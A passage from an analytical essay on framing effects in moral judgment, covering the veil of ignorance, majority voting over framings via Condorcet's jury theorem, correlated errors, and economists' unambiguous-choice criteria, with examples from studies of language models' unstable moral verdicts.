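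The veil of ignorance removes the tendency to favor one's own interests, which nearly everyone recognizes as a bias. It also adds a way of combining people's interests. Someone who might turn out to be any of six people will weigh one death against five much as a single person weighs a small risk against a large one. For someone who thinks that nobody may use a man's body to stop a train, the decisive fact is whether the one person dies as a means or as a side effect. The veil leaves that fact out, because the odds of survival are the same either way.

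*The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey of public attitudes to rationing in neonatal intensive care, includes a case that makes the omission easier to see. Respondents had to send a lifeboat either to five people or to one, and the overwhelming majority chose the five. Some egalitarian philosophers would toss a coin. Behind the veil, a person who wants to survive would prefer sending the boat to the five, because that gives them a five in six chance of survival and the coin toss gives them one in two. These philosophers object that the one person has no chance at all once the policy is in force, and behind the veil nobody knows that they are that person.

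Philosophers also disagree about which health policy people would choose behind the veil, according to the survey's discussion. Many think Rawls's veil favors the worst off, whereas someone who only wants to maximize their chance of surviving would choose to save the larger number. So the veil alone doesn't determine the answer, which also depends on how the people behind it feel about risk.

In the disease problem, a chooser behind the veil of ignorance would be indifferent between the two programs. If nobody knows who the 200 survivors of the sure program will be, each of the 600 people has a one-in-three chance of surviving, the same chance as under the gamble. The programs therefore remain tied, as they are in expected number of survivors, unless the chooser cares about something besides their own survival, such as whether anyone else survives.

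Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings further support consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. But the procedure asks people what they would want if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, so it already gives great weight to how many people are saved. Using it as a neutral test between consequentialists and people who think some acts are wrong even when they save more lives would be circular. It is much more convincing as a check on selfishness in cases where nobody thinks the agent's means matter.

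### Can any description be neutral?

Each of these candidates removes some influence on the verdict and adds or keeps another. That suggests a general objection to the procedure, which has five premises:

1. Any usable description of a case states some facts, omits others, and puts them in some order.
2. Which facts a description states, and how prominently, can change people's verdicts.
3. To call a description neutral is therefore to claim that it omits nothing important and does not give any fact more prominence than it deserves.
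4. That is a moral claim, and people can dispute it just as they dispute the verdicts.
5. The verdict that people give under the description can't support this claim, because the claim is supposed to show that the verdict deserves trust.

If all five are true, someone who settles a framing conflict by choosing the neutral framing is relying on an earlier moral judgment, and needs a separate argument for that judgment.

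The first two premises are hard to deny, and the framing experiments support the second. The last is the usual rule against circular reasoning. The third is the weakest because it sets too high a standard. A description can be better than its rivals without being perfect, just as one map can be more accurate than another although both leave things out.

The best reply to the objection is that if one description contains everything in another and also a fact that all sides consider relevant, a reasoner should prefer the verdict given under the fuller description because it is better informed. People need only agree that the extra fact matters, not on how much. On this basis they can prefer the description of a new treatment that includes the old treatment's survival rate, and the description of two gambles that shows their combined outcome. Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2016), in *Judging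 the morality of utilitarian actions*, similarly trace irrational moral judgments to poor access to utilitarian information, the facts about how much good an act does overall.

The reply works against descriptions that leave out something important, but adding facts does not always help. A version of the disease problem that mentioned the nationality of the 600 people would omit less than the original but might well produce worse verdicts. The reply avoids this problem only by counting facts that all sides accept as relevant, and the sides may not agree on which those are. In the pushing case, a utilitarian may want the description to stress the five lives, and an opponent may want it to stress that the man never agreed to die. The description can include both facts, but someone still has to decide which comes first and how much detail to give each.

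The more serious limit on choosing a neutral framing is that framing experiments usually compare descriptions that state the same facts. If 600 people are in danger, "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" give the same information. Someone can judge the case again under a wording that includes both numbers, and that verdict has a better claim to be kept than either earlier one. But the fuller wording can't settle a disagreement between two people who have both used it, and one person's verdict may still change with the order of the numbers.

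### Neutral ways of asking a language model

A verdict can also depend on how someone asks for it. Researchers can study this more easily in language models than in people, because they can put the same case to a model many times without the earlier answers affecting the later ones.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models released by early 2025 assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Changing a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as the models changed when they saw the same text again. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, flipped 24.3%. The researchers warn that such retellings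 can subtly change who seems responsible or what someone seems to have intended, so some of these flips may be reasonable.

They then changed only the instructions, which they call the protocol. In the standard protocol, the model gave a verdict and then an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts on unaltered stories. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Removing the instructions, so that the model just replied to the story, changed 55%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the protocol matters more than any change to the story.

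That comparison is uncertain for two reasons. First, the protocol tests used a smaller sample, chosen so that each type of verdict appeared equally often in one model's first answers. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of fragile verdicts, which probably inflated the effect of the protocol relative to that of rewording. Second, the 55% depends on another model's classification of free-form replies, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time. But they agreed 89% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, and the protocol also made a large difference on that measure.

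Even the protocol without instructions, which imposes no categories, is not neutral, because it too puts the model in a role. Without instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical advice, as if to a friend. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator was 9.2%, compared with 38.2% under the standard protocol, and 21% of the replies without instructions reached no verdict. A forced choice prevents the models from evading the question but makes them act as judges and fit every conflict into a few types of blame. Asking for an explanation first produced more verdicts of shared or no blame than asking for the verdict first, and the system prompt produced more that blamed a single party. Deciding which role suits a moral question requires a view about what a moral verdict is for.

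In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal worded with either "should" or "should not". One dilemma concerned a poor repairman whose daughter needs surgery, and the proposal was either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". They counted agreeing with the first or disagreeing with the second as endorsing the robbery. The American commercial models endorsed it 40% of the time under "should" and 98% of the time under "should not". Averaged over all the dilemmas, endorsement by four small open-weight models, which anyone can download, rose from 24% to 77%. The Chinese commercial models moved the other way, from 37% to 21%.

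These figures do not all represent reversed moral verdicts. "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" are not exact opposites, because someone who thinks the robbery permissible but not required can consistently reject both. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this but say it hardly matters in practice, since human coders found that view in only one of 198 responses. A larger problem is that many models rejected the "should not" proposal and then gave reasons against the robbery or whatever act was at issue. Of 102 coded responses that the measure counted as endorsing the act, 39 did not endorse it, and 25 of those opposed it. After correction for this, models endorsed the act 34% of the time under "should" and 26% under "should not", averaged over all models. This gap is much smaller than the gaps for single groups, although an average can hide groups that move in opposite directions.

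The audit gives a reason, independent of any moral view, to prefer one way of asking. If a model's one-word answer contradicts its own reasoning, the answer doesn't record the model's verdict, so a question that produces fewer contradictions is a better measure. Contradictions appeared in 15% of responses to the negated wordings and 6% of responses to the affirmative ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. The question could also let the model answer that an act is required, permitted or forbidden, so that a model that thinks both acting and not acting are permitted wouldn't look inconsistent.

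This criterion can rule out questions that models misread, but a question that a model reads correctly may still lead it to the wrong moral answer. Elkins and Chun suggest asking in both wordings rather than relying on one, and flagging any disagreement before anyone acts on the answer, though they have not yet tested how well this works. In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky similarly advised people to describe a decision in more than one way and see whether their preference holds.

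## Following the majority of framings

Kahneman and Tversky advise describing a decision in more than one way, which can show that a verdict changes with the framing. Their advice is easy to extend into a rule for choosing between verdicts. The reasoner writes the case in many framings and keeps the verdict reached under most of them. Someone who approves of an act under nine framings and condemns it under two would keep the approval and treat the two condemnations as mistakes.

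Following the majority doesn't require a neutral framing. Even if every description is slanted, the slants should cancel out when there are enough of them and they point in different directions. Whether they cancel out depends on how the mistakes made under different framings are related.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about juries that choose by majority between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every juror has the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is greater than one half, and that the jurors' errors are independent, so that learning that one juror is wrong doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the size of the jury (kept odd to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

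To apply the theorem to a single judge, we can treat each framing as a juror, which is "right" when the judge's verdict under it is right. Suppose there are five independent framings, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

| Framings that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.7⁵ = 0.168 |
| Exactly four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360 |
| Exactly three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309 |

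These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Nine such framings would reach 90%.

The 84% is an average over close and lopsided votes. Each vote for one answer cancels a vote for the other, so only the margin counts as evidence. In this example, 44% of votes split 3 to 2, and those majorities are right 70% of the time, no better than a single framing. A majority of 4 to 1 is right 93% of the time. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) makes the same point about people who consult several AI systems. With 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

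Some disagreement is normal even when the majority is reliable. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will dissent in about 61% of votes. So a few framings that produce a different verdict are not evidence that the rule has failed.

Both of Condorcet's conditions on accuracy matter. If each of the five framings were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time, and adding framings would lower that figure further. The framings' accuracy can also be too unequal. If one framing is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the judge would do better to follow the best framing alone, if the judge knew which one it was.

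The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and philosophers dispute whether moral questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that the correct answer can depend on human beings. It could be set by a standard that a society has constructed for itself, as long as that standard was in place before the vote. The right verdict therefore can't be defined as whichever one most framings favor, because the majority would then be right by definition and we would learn nothing about its reliability from the theorem.

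Majority voting works best when a model's verdicts vary at random. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave language models each story three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times for 96.1% of the stories, compared with 86.6% for DeepSeek V3. If the inconsistencies happen by chance, they are independent, and a majority of repeated answers will recover the model's usual verdict. But repetition doesn't help when a particular wording usually leads the model to the wrong verdict.

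### When framings fail together

Suppose again that each of five framings is right in 70 cases out of 100, so that together they make 150 mistakes. If all five fail in the same 30 cases, the majority is right 70% of the time, no better than a single framing. If no more than two ever fail in the same case, the majority is always right. If the mistakes always come in threes, the majority is wrong in 50 cases, and following it is worse than following any one framing. So even when we know how accurate each framing is, the value of following the majority depends on *correlated errors*, mistakes that several framings tend to make on the same cases.

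Jurors can make correlated errors without influencing each other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a secret ballot prevents influence, but the jurors have still heard the same witnesses and share a language and many assumptions. One judge's verdicts under several framings have even more in common, since they come from the same mind. If a judge believes that foreigners' lives count for less, the belief will probably affect the verdict under every framing.

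Following the majority helps less when the same prejudice affects the judge under every framing. Suppose that under each framing the judge is right 80% of the time in 80% of cases, but only 30% of the time in the other 20%, which touch on a prejudice. Errors are independent within each group of cases, and each framing is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five framings is right in 94% of the ordinary cases and 16% of the others, or 79% overall, compared with 84% if errors were independent across all cases. Adding more framings never raises the figure above 81%, and it eventually settles at 80%, because the majority becomes nearly always right about ordinary cases and nearly always wrong where the prejudice operates.

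*Odds Law* (2026) proves this in general. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that something the voters share has pushed their accuracy below one half. The same work gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of *n* correlated ones is worth, judged by how steady the split in their vote is:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones. Paraphrases of a single sentence are probably much more correlated. At 0.9, ten paraphrases count as 1.1 independent votes, so writing nine more versions of a sentence adds almost nothing.

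One might try to restore independence by considering only cases that are alike in everything the framings share, including their difficulty and whether they involve a prejudice. Within such a set of cases, any remaining errors may well be independent. But in some sets the judge will usually be wrong, which violates the condition that *p* is greater than one half. Dietrich (2008) argues that for this kind of reason the theorem's two conditions are never justified at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker theorem that avoids this difficulty by assuming only that favorable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavorable ones. Under this theorem, larger groups of voters are still more reliable than smaller ones, but even a very large group can be wrong.

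Experiments on language models suggest how much majorities gain in practice. In the closest parallel to one judge under several framings, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three different set-ups to classify speakers at city council meetings. The set-ups were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point more than the best set-up. The majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent, but 70–76% of each set-up's errors also occurred in at least one other set-up.

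Using different models doesn't guarantee a gain either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 models across four tasks, reports that correlated errors keep a majority vote's error rate above zero however large the committee is. It also shows that the best voting threshold may not be a simple majority if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

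### Estimating error rates without an answer key

The researchers in these studies knew the right answers, so they could see that errors coincided. With moral cases, we can observe only how often the framings agree. Under certain conditions, though, agreement rates are enough to work out how often each framing is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) shows this for computer programs that sort items into two classes.

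Take a large set of yes-or-no cases that a judge has answered under two framings. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the error rates under each, and let *a* be the share of cases in which the two verdicts agree. The verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent,

*a* = (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) + *e*₁*e*₂

which rearranges to

2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

The quantity 1 − 2*e* is 1 for a framing that is always right, 0 for one that is right half the time, and negative for one that is usually wrong.

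Two framings give one equation with two unknowns. If they agree in 74% of cases, the product on the right is 0.48, which fits error rates of 10% and 20% but also 0% and 26%. A third framing adds two more pairs and only one more unknown. Suppose that framings 1 and 2 agree in 74% of cases, 1 and 3 in 66%, and 2 and 3 in 62%. Then:

- (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂) = 0.48
- (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₃) = 0.32
- (1 − 2*e*₂)(1 − 2*e*₃) = 0.24

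Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2*e*₁)² = 0.64. If 1 − 2*e*₁ is 0.8, then *e*₁ is 0.1, and the other equations give *e*₂ = 0.2 and *e*₃ = 0.3. When framings 1 and 3 conflict, the reasoner therefore has grounds for keeping the verdict under framing 1 without appealing to any moral principle.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it gives error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. These fit the three agreement rates equally well but make framing 1 the least accurate instead of the most accurate. Agreement rates alone can't determine which set of error rates is right, because reversing every verdict under every framing leaves them all unchanged.

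Platanios and colleagues excluded the second solution by assuming that each program does better than chance. They called this assumption very reasonable, and for their programs it was, since anyone can check whether the Monongahela is a river. In a moral dispute, it may be the very thing people disagree about. We only need to assume it for one framing, because the three products are positive, so if one framing is better than chance, all three are. But a critic may deny that any of them is. An eighteenth-century slaveholder judging cases about what slaves are owed could be wrong most of the time under any wording, and his verdicts could still show agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%.

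The independence assumption also causes errors. Two framings that are wrong together still agree, so shared mistakes make both look more accurate. Suppose every framing leads the judge in the example to the wrong verdict in 20% of cases, and the error rates in the other cases are 10%, 20% and 30% as before. The true overall error rates are then 28%, 36% and 44%. The agreement rates rise to about 79%, 73% and 70%, and the equations give error rates of 9%, 15% and 22%. The ranking of the framings is still correct, but the estimates leave out the 20% of cases that every framing gets wrong.

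Platanios and colleagues had this problem with programs from a system that learns facts by reading the web. When they assumed that three of the programs erred independently, their estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the 0% to 50% range they knew to be possible. The system's designers had worked hard to make the programs err independently, but pairs of programs were wrong together roughly eight or nine times as often as independence would predict.

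Without the independence assumption, there are too few equations to determine the error rates. Three framings have seven unknown error rates, counting the rates at which two or all three fail together, but only four agreement rates. Adding framings doesn't help, because *N* framings leave *N* more unknowns than equations. Platanios and colleagues therefore chose the solution in which errors were closest to independent. This reduced the average discrepancy to about half a percentage point for four programs on the web data, and it ranked the programs correctly in all 15 categories. In a harder task, where programs used brain scans to tell which passage of a novel someone was reading, the estimates were off by 11 points with four programs and 4 points with eight.

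These results are good, but the researchers could tell only by comparing them with the true answers. If a judge is prejudiced, the solution closest to independence is the one that makes the prejudice look smallest. The method also discards information that could matter in a moral case. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects that it records only how often classifiers agree, not the full pattern of their votes. Agreement rates alone can't show whether a framing makes a judge too lenient or too harsh.

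### Which framings get a vote

The majority verdict depends on which framings someone chooses to count. Imagine a judge in the disease problem who always prefers the sure program when the wording mentions survivors and the gamble when it mentions deaths. If the list of framings is "200 will be saved", "200 will survive" and "400 will die", the sure program wins two to one. If someone adds "400 will lose their lives" and "400 will not survive", the gamble wins three to two, even though every wording is accurate and the judge has not changed any answers.

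Pollsters can draw a random sample from a known population of voters, but framings have no such population, since there is no limit to the number of sentences that describe a case. We could sample from the descriptions that people actually use, but people's wording tends to reveal their preferences, as Sher and McKenzie found. A sample of common descriptions would therefore partly reflect what the speakers already thought, and following the majority of framings would amount to an indirect opinion poll.

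Giving each type of framing one vote, however many examples it has, would stop people from padding the list with paraphrases. This could make a difference in the 37.9% of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's dilemmas where verdicts held up under surface edits, such as a changed detail, but flipped when the story was retold from another point of view. If the original, the three edited versions and the two retellings of such a story each get a vote, the original verdict wins with at least four votes out of six, because the surface edits are nearly copies of the original. If the original and its near-copies share one vote and the retellings share another, the result is a tie whenever both retellings go the other way.

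It is hard to say what makes two framings the same type. Framings that nearly always produce the same verdict could share a vote, but this rule may penalize the accurate ones. Two framings may agree because one is practically a copy of the other or because both are usually right, and we can't tell which from the votes alone without knowing the correct verdicts.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also wrote six versions of each story that added a persuasive remark, and it isn't clear that these should count toward the majority. When the narrator reported that most people thought he had overreacted, verdicts against him rose by 4.3 percentage points. When he insisted that he had done nothing wrong, they also rose, by 1.9 points. The opinions of people who know him may be evidence about what happened. If so, the remark changes the case and not just its framing. Whoever lists the framings to be counted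 first has to decide whether each one describes the same case.

Even after choosing the framings, we have to decide which verdicts count as the same. Suppose a model blames the narrator under three framings, the other party under two and no one under two. Blaming the narrator gets the most votes if we count the three verdicts separately, but four of the seven framings clear him if we count only whether he is blamed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 42% of the flips caused by rewriting the stories didn't change whether the narrator was blamed, so the two ways of counting will often give different results.

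The best way to stop either side from padding the list of framings is probably to have people who disagree about the case nominate equal numbers of them before anyone sees a verdict. This is fair, but if the judge follows the slant of each wording, the vote will tend to be nearly tied, like the 47% to 53% split in the disease problem when both versions count equally. A rule that required every framing to agree would at least not be affected by padding, since repeating a framing cannot create or break unanimity.

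### Averages that match no framing

For a single yes-or-no question, the majority verdict is always one that the judge gave under some framing, but combining the majority answers to several connected questions can produce a set of verdicts that the judge never gave under any framing. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five language models could rank seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. Each question presented two one-sentence stories that violated different principles and asked which was morally worse. They used all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. They read the probability the model assigned to each answer, so they did not need to ask repeatedly.

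A model's choices fit a ranking only if they contain no circles, such as judging disloyalty worse than unfairness, unfairness worse than disrespect, and disrespect worse than disloyalty. Wasson and colleagues found that 36 of the 60 sets of choices fit a single ranking when any preference of at least 50% counted. Only 8 did when every preference had to reach 90%, and only 13 fit a mixture of several rankings. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the circles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

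The researchers then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair. For four of the five models, the averages fit a single ranking, and also a mixture of rankings. The four averaged rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, which is how most people ranked them in an earlier study. But the averaged rankings did not match those from any of the individual sets, so the averages alone would give the misleading impression that these models share an orderly, humanlike set of values.

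Averaging can produce order where there was none, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model compares principles A, B and C in two sets:

| Which violation is worse? | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rather than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B rather than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A rather than C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

In set 1, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Set 2 reverses all three judgments. Neither set fits a ranking, but the averages rank A worst, then B, then C. Condorcet discovered that majority voting can also turn consistent rankings into a circle. If one framing yields the order A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A is above B in two of the three framings, B is above C in two, and C is above A in two.

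Wasson and colleagues average over both severity and order, but only reversing the order tests framing. As they acknowledge, a model that ranks the principles differently for mild and severe violations may be responding to a real moral difference. The choice of stories may also explain some of the similarity between models, because human raters had judged the physical harms more severe than the acts of disloyalty at every level. The models also answered without reasoning first, which may have made their choices less stable. None of this affects the point about averaging, which is that we need to see the results for each framing before we can attribute moral priorities averaged over many framings to a judge.

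### Treating the majority as the answer key

A majority verdict can be used to grade each framing, or each judge, by how closely it matches. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) graded several language models this way in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, using 42,501 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Each model rated how acceptable the narrator's conduct was, from 0 to 1, under five approaches to ethics, including deontology, which judges acts by duties, and utilitarianism.

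Their method first combines the models' ratings into a probability that each dilemma is acceptable, giving more weight to models with higher estimated reliability. It then re-estimates each model's reliability from how sharply its ratings separate the dilemmas that are acceptable according to the combined ratings from the rest. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

Yuan and colleagues then gave each model an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's approvals that are correct with the share of the correct approvals that the model makes. They counted an approval as correct if it agreed with the pool. Before any adjustment, GPT-4o mini scored 89 out of 100 for justice, and Llama 2 13B scored 38 for deontology. The researchers adjusted Llama so that it agreed more with the pool. They say they sought "coherence over correctness" because such dilemmas rarely have an objectively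 correct answer. Yet they also suggest that a model that systematically departs from the consensus has probably misunderstood a moral concept. That inference is sound only if the consensus is mostly right.

Suppose five judges answer 100 cases. Three share a prejudice that makes them wrong in the same 30 cases, and they are right in the other 70. The remaining two are right every time. The majority is wrong in 30 cases, so if judges are scored by how often they agree with it, the three prejudiced judges score 100% and the two perfect judges score 70%. A method that gives more influence to judges who match the consensus will then give even less to the two who were right.

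To check their method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that rated each dilemma 0 or 1 at random. When they simply averaged the ratings, the fake model's extreme answers dominated, and it matched the average better than any real model. Under their own method, it scored poorly and hardly affected the rest. The method can therefore discount a judge whose errors are random and independent of everyone else's, but the test does not cover errors that several models share. Yuan and colleagues list as an open question how to tell a better moral consensus from a worse one.

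The scores also depend on which models are in the pool. When the researchers added a fifth model, Claude's score for justice fell from 75.8 to 74.3, although its ratings were the same. Like the agreement equations, the calculation would fit the ratings equally well if "acceptable" and "unacceptable" were swapped throughout. Yuan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by starting from the assumption that high ratings go with acceptable conduct, much as Platanios and colleagues assumed that their programs were better than chance.

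If we grade framings in the same way, we trust a framing more when its verdicts match those of the others. Suppose four descriptions of the pushing case mention halfway through that the man refused to be pushed, and a fifth opens with his refusal. The judge may well condemn the push only under the fifth. That description would then get the lowest score, even if the man's refusal should decide the case.

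## Keeping only what every framing supports

A more cautious rule keeps a verdict only if every framing supports it. Where two framings conflict, the reasoner gives up both verdicts and suspends judgment about which is right. A respondent who preferred the sure program under the "saved" wording and the gamble under the "die" wording would stop believing that either program is better, without concluding that they are equally good.

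This rule gives up more than logic requires. If one program really is better, one of the discarded verdicts was true. But the reasoner doesn't need a neutral wording or a way to weigh one framing against another. Economists have stated the rule most exactly because they usually judge what is good for people by what people choose, and choices also change with the framing.

### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe a choice situation as a set of options plus an "ancillary condition", a feature that may affect the choice but should make no difference to someone evaluating the options, such as the order in which they appear. A framing is one kind of ancillary condition. Option *x* is *unambiguously chosen* over *y* if the person never chooses *y* under any framing when *x* is available. The person need not choose *x* either, since they may choose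 a third option.

Suppose a third program in the disease problem would save 100 people for certain. Someone who always wants more survivors would never choose it over saving 200 for certain, under either wording, so the program that saves 200 is unambiguously better. If the same person switches between the program that saves 200 and the gamble when the wording changes, those two stay unranked.

A criterion that ranked A above B, B above C and C above A would be useless for deciding what to do. Bernheim and Rangel prove that theirs never produces such a circle, assuming that the person always chooses something and that we know what they would choose from every finite set of options. If there were a circle of three and the person were offered all three options at once, they couldn't choose B with A available, C with B available, or A with C available. They would have nothing left to choose,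 which contradicts the first assumption. The same argument works for longer circles.

The assumption about sets of options matters because the criterion can produce a circle without it. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. These three choices alone would produce a circle, but if the person also takes *a* when all three are available, *c* no longer beats *a* and the circle disappears. Moral experiments often ask only about pairs. Wasson and colleagues had language models compare two stories at a time and found many circles. The cautious rule would not remove a circle that appeared under every framing.

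Bernheim and Rangel also show that no criterion can rank more pairs than unambiguous choice does without overruling some of the person's choices. A criterion overrules a choice if it implies that another option available at the time was better. Suppose a criterion ranks *x* above *y* where unambiguous choice does not. The person must have chosen *y* on some occasion when *x* was available, because otherwise unambiguous choice would also rank *x* above *y*, and the criterion overrules that choice of *y*.

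### How much the rule leaves undecided

This caution can leave most cases undecided. In the earlier example, a judge has five framings, each right 70% of the time, with independent errors. The majority verdict is right 84% of the time. All five framings are right in 16.8% of cases (0.7⁵) and all five are wrong in 0.2% (0.3⁵), so a judge who requires unanimity reaches a verdict in only 17% of cases. Those verdicts are right 98.6% of the time.

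Correlated errors also make the rule less accurate. Suppose, as before, that each framing is right 80% of the time in ordinary cases but only 30% of the time in the fifth of cases that touch on a prejudice. The five framings now agree in about 30% of cases, and 89% of the unanimous verdicts are right. Nearly all the wrong ones are in cases that touch on the prejudice, where unanimous verdicts are wrong 98.6% of the time. The judge should therefore trust unanimity least in those cases.

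Testing more framings can only reduce the number of rankings. A single misleading framing is enough to block a sound verdict, and someone who dislikes a verdict can look for such a framing. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if we counted every conceivable choice situation, conflicts might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide".

The rule settles more when the question is one of degree. Bernheim, in a later restatement of the approach, imagines someone who will accept anywhere from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on the framing. He concludes that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to this person, without looking for the true price.

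We can do the same with lives. Suppose that under the "saved" wording someone prefers the sure program to the gamble if it saves at least 150 people, but under the "die" wording only if it saves at least 300. Under both wordings, this person prefers the sure program when it saves 300 or more and the gamble when it saves fewer than 150. They have to suspend judgment only for the numbers in between, which unfortunately include 200, the number in the original problem.

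### Discarding some framings

Bernheim and Rangel allow an evaluator to leave out choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. They imagine a person who chooses *x* after hearing the options described, but *y* when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we have a reason to trust the choice of *x*. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right, and nobody would conclude that they want to be hit. Leaving out such choices can add rankings but never removes any.

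This permission is narrow because Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options and would have chosen differently otherwise. A woman who picks a box because she thinks it contains bananas has not made a mistake if it contains pears and she prefers pears to what is in the other box. In the disease problem, we could discard the "saved" framing for a respondent who took "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", if the number was meant to be exact and a correct reading would change the choice. If a respondent understood both versions and still chose differently, Bernheim's definition gives us no reason to discard either one.

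Bernheim and Rangel argue that if we ask a person which of their choices should count, the answer is just one more choice, made in a situation of its own. Giving it priority over the others is arbitrary unless we can justify it, and asking the person to justify it by choosing again raises the same question about the new choice. The person's answers at successive levels may also contradict each other.

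Sometimes every choice a person makes is suspect, as with severe dementia. For these cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose thinking is not impaired.

### Learning from consistent choosers

Unambiguous choice requires knowing what a person would do under several framings, but most data show each person under only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what consistent choosers prefer without identifying any of them. They make four assumptions:

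1. The framing does not change which option a person really prefers.
2. The framing a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose, as when researchers assign it at random.
3. People who would choose the same option under both framings prefer that option.
4. When the framing changes people's choices, it moves them all in the same direction.

Let *H* be the share of people who pick an option under the framing that favors it, and *L* the share who pick it under the other framing. Anyone who picks the option under the unfavorable framing would also have picked it under the favorable one, because of the fourth assumption. So *L* is the share of people who always pick it. By the same reasoning, the 1 − *H* who reject it under the favorable framing would always reject it. Therefore

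share of consistent choosers = *L* + 1 − *H*

share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = *L* / (*L* + 1 − *H*)

For the sure program in the disease problem, *H* is 0.72 and *L* is 0.22. Consistent choosers make up 0.22 + 0.28 = 0.50 of the respondents, and 0.22/0.50 = 44% of them prefer the sure program. With groups of this size, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the 44% does not establish that most consistent choosers prefer the gamble.

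Without the fourth assumption, 44% is an upper limit. Suppose that 10% of respondents are contrary, choosing the gamble under "saved" and the sure program under "die". The formula would count them as consistent choosers, because they are part of both the 22% and the 28%. Removing them leaves 12% who always choose the sure program and 18% who always choose the gamble, so the sure program's share of consistent choosers falls to 40%. In general, contrary respondents move the formula's result closer to one half.

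Consistent choosers may differ from everyone else. Goldin and Reck studied a company that changed its pension plan in 1998. When new employees had to sign up to join, 49.1% did. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 85.9% stayed in. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of them preferred to join.

Groups with a larger share of consistent choosers also had a larger share of employees who preferred to join, which suggests that inconsistent employees were less likely to prefer joining. Goldin and Reck estimated that 70.9% of the inconsistent employees preferred to join, assuming that employees of the same pay, age, sex and race had the same preferences whether or not they were consistent. The figure fell to 56.1% in a model where people override the default only if the outcome matters enough to them. Without an assumption of this kind, the data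 show only that between 49.1% and 85.9% of all employees preferred to join.

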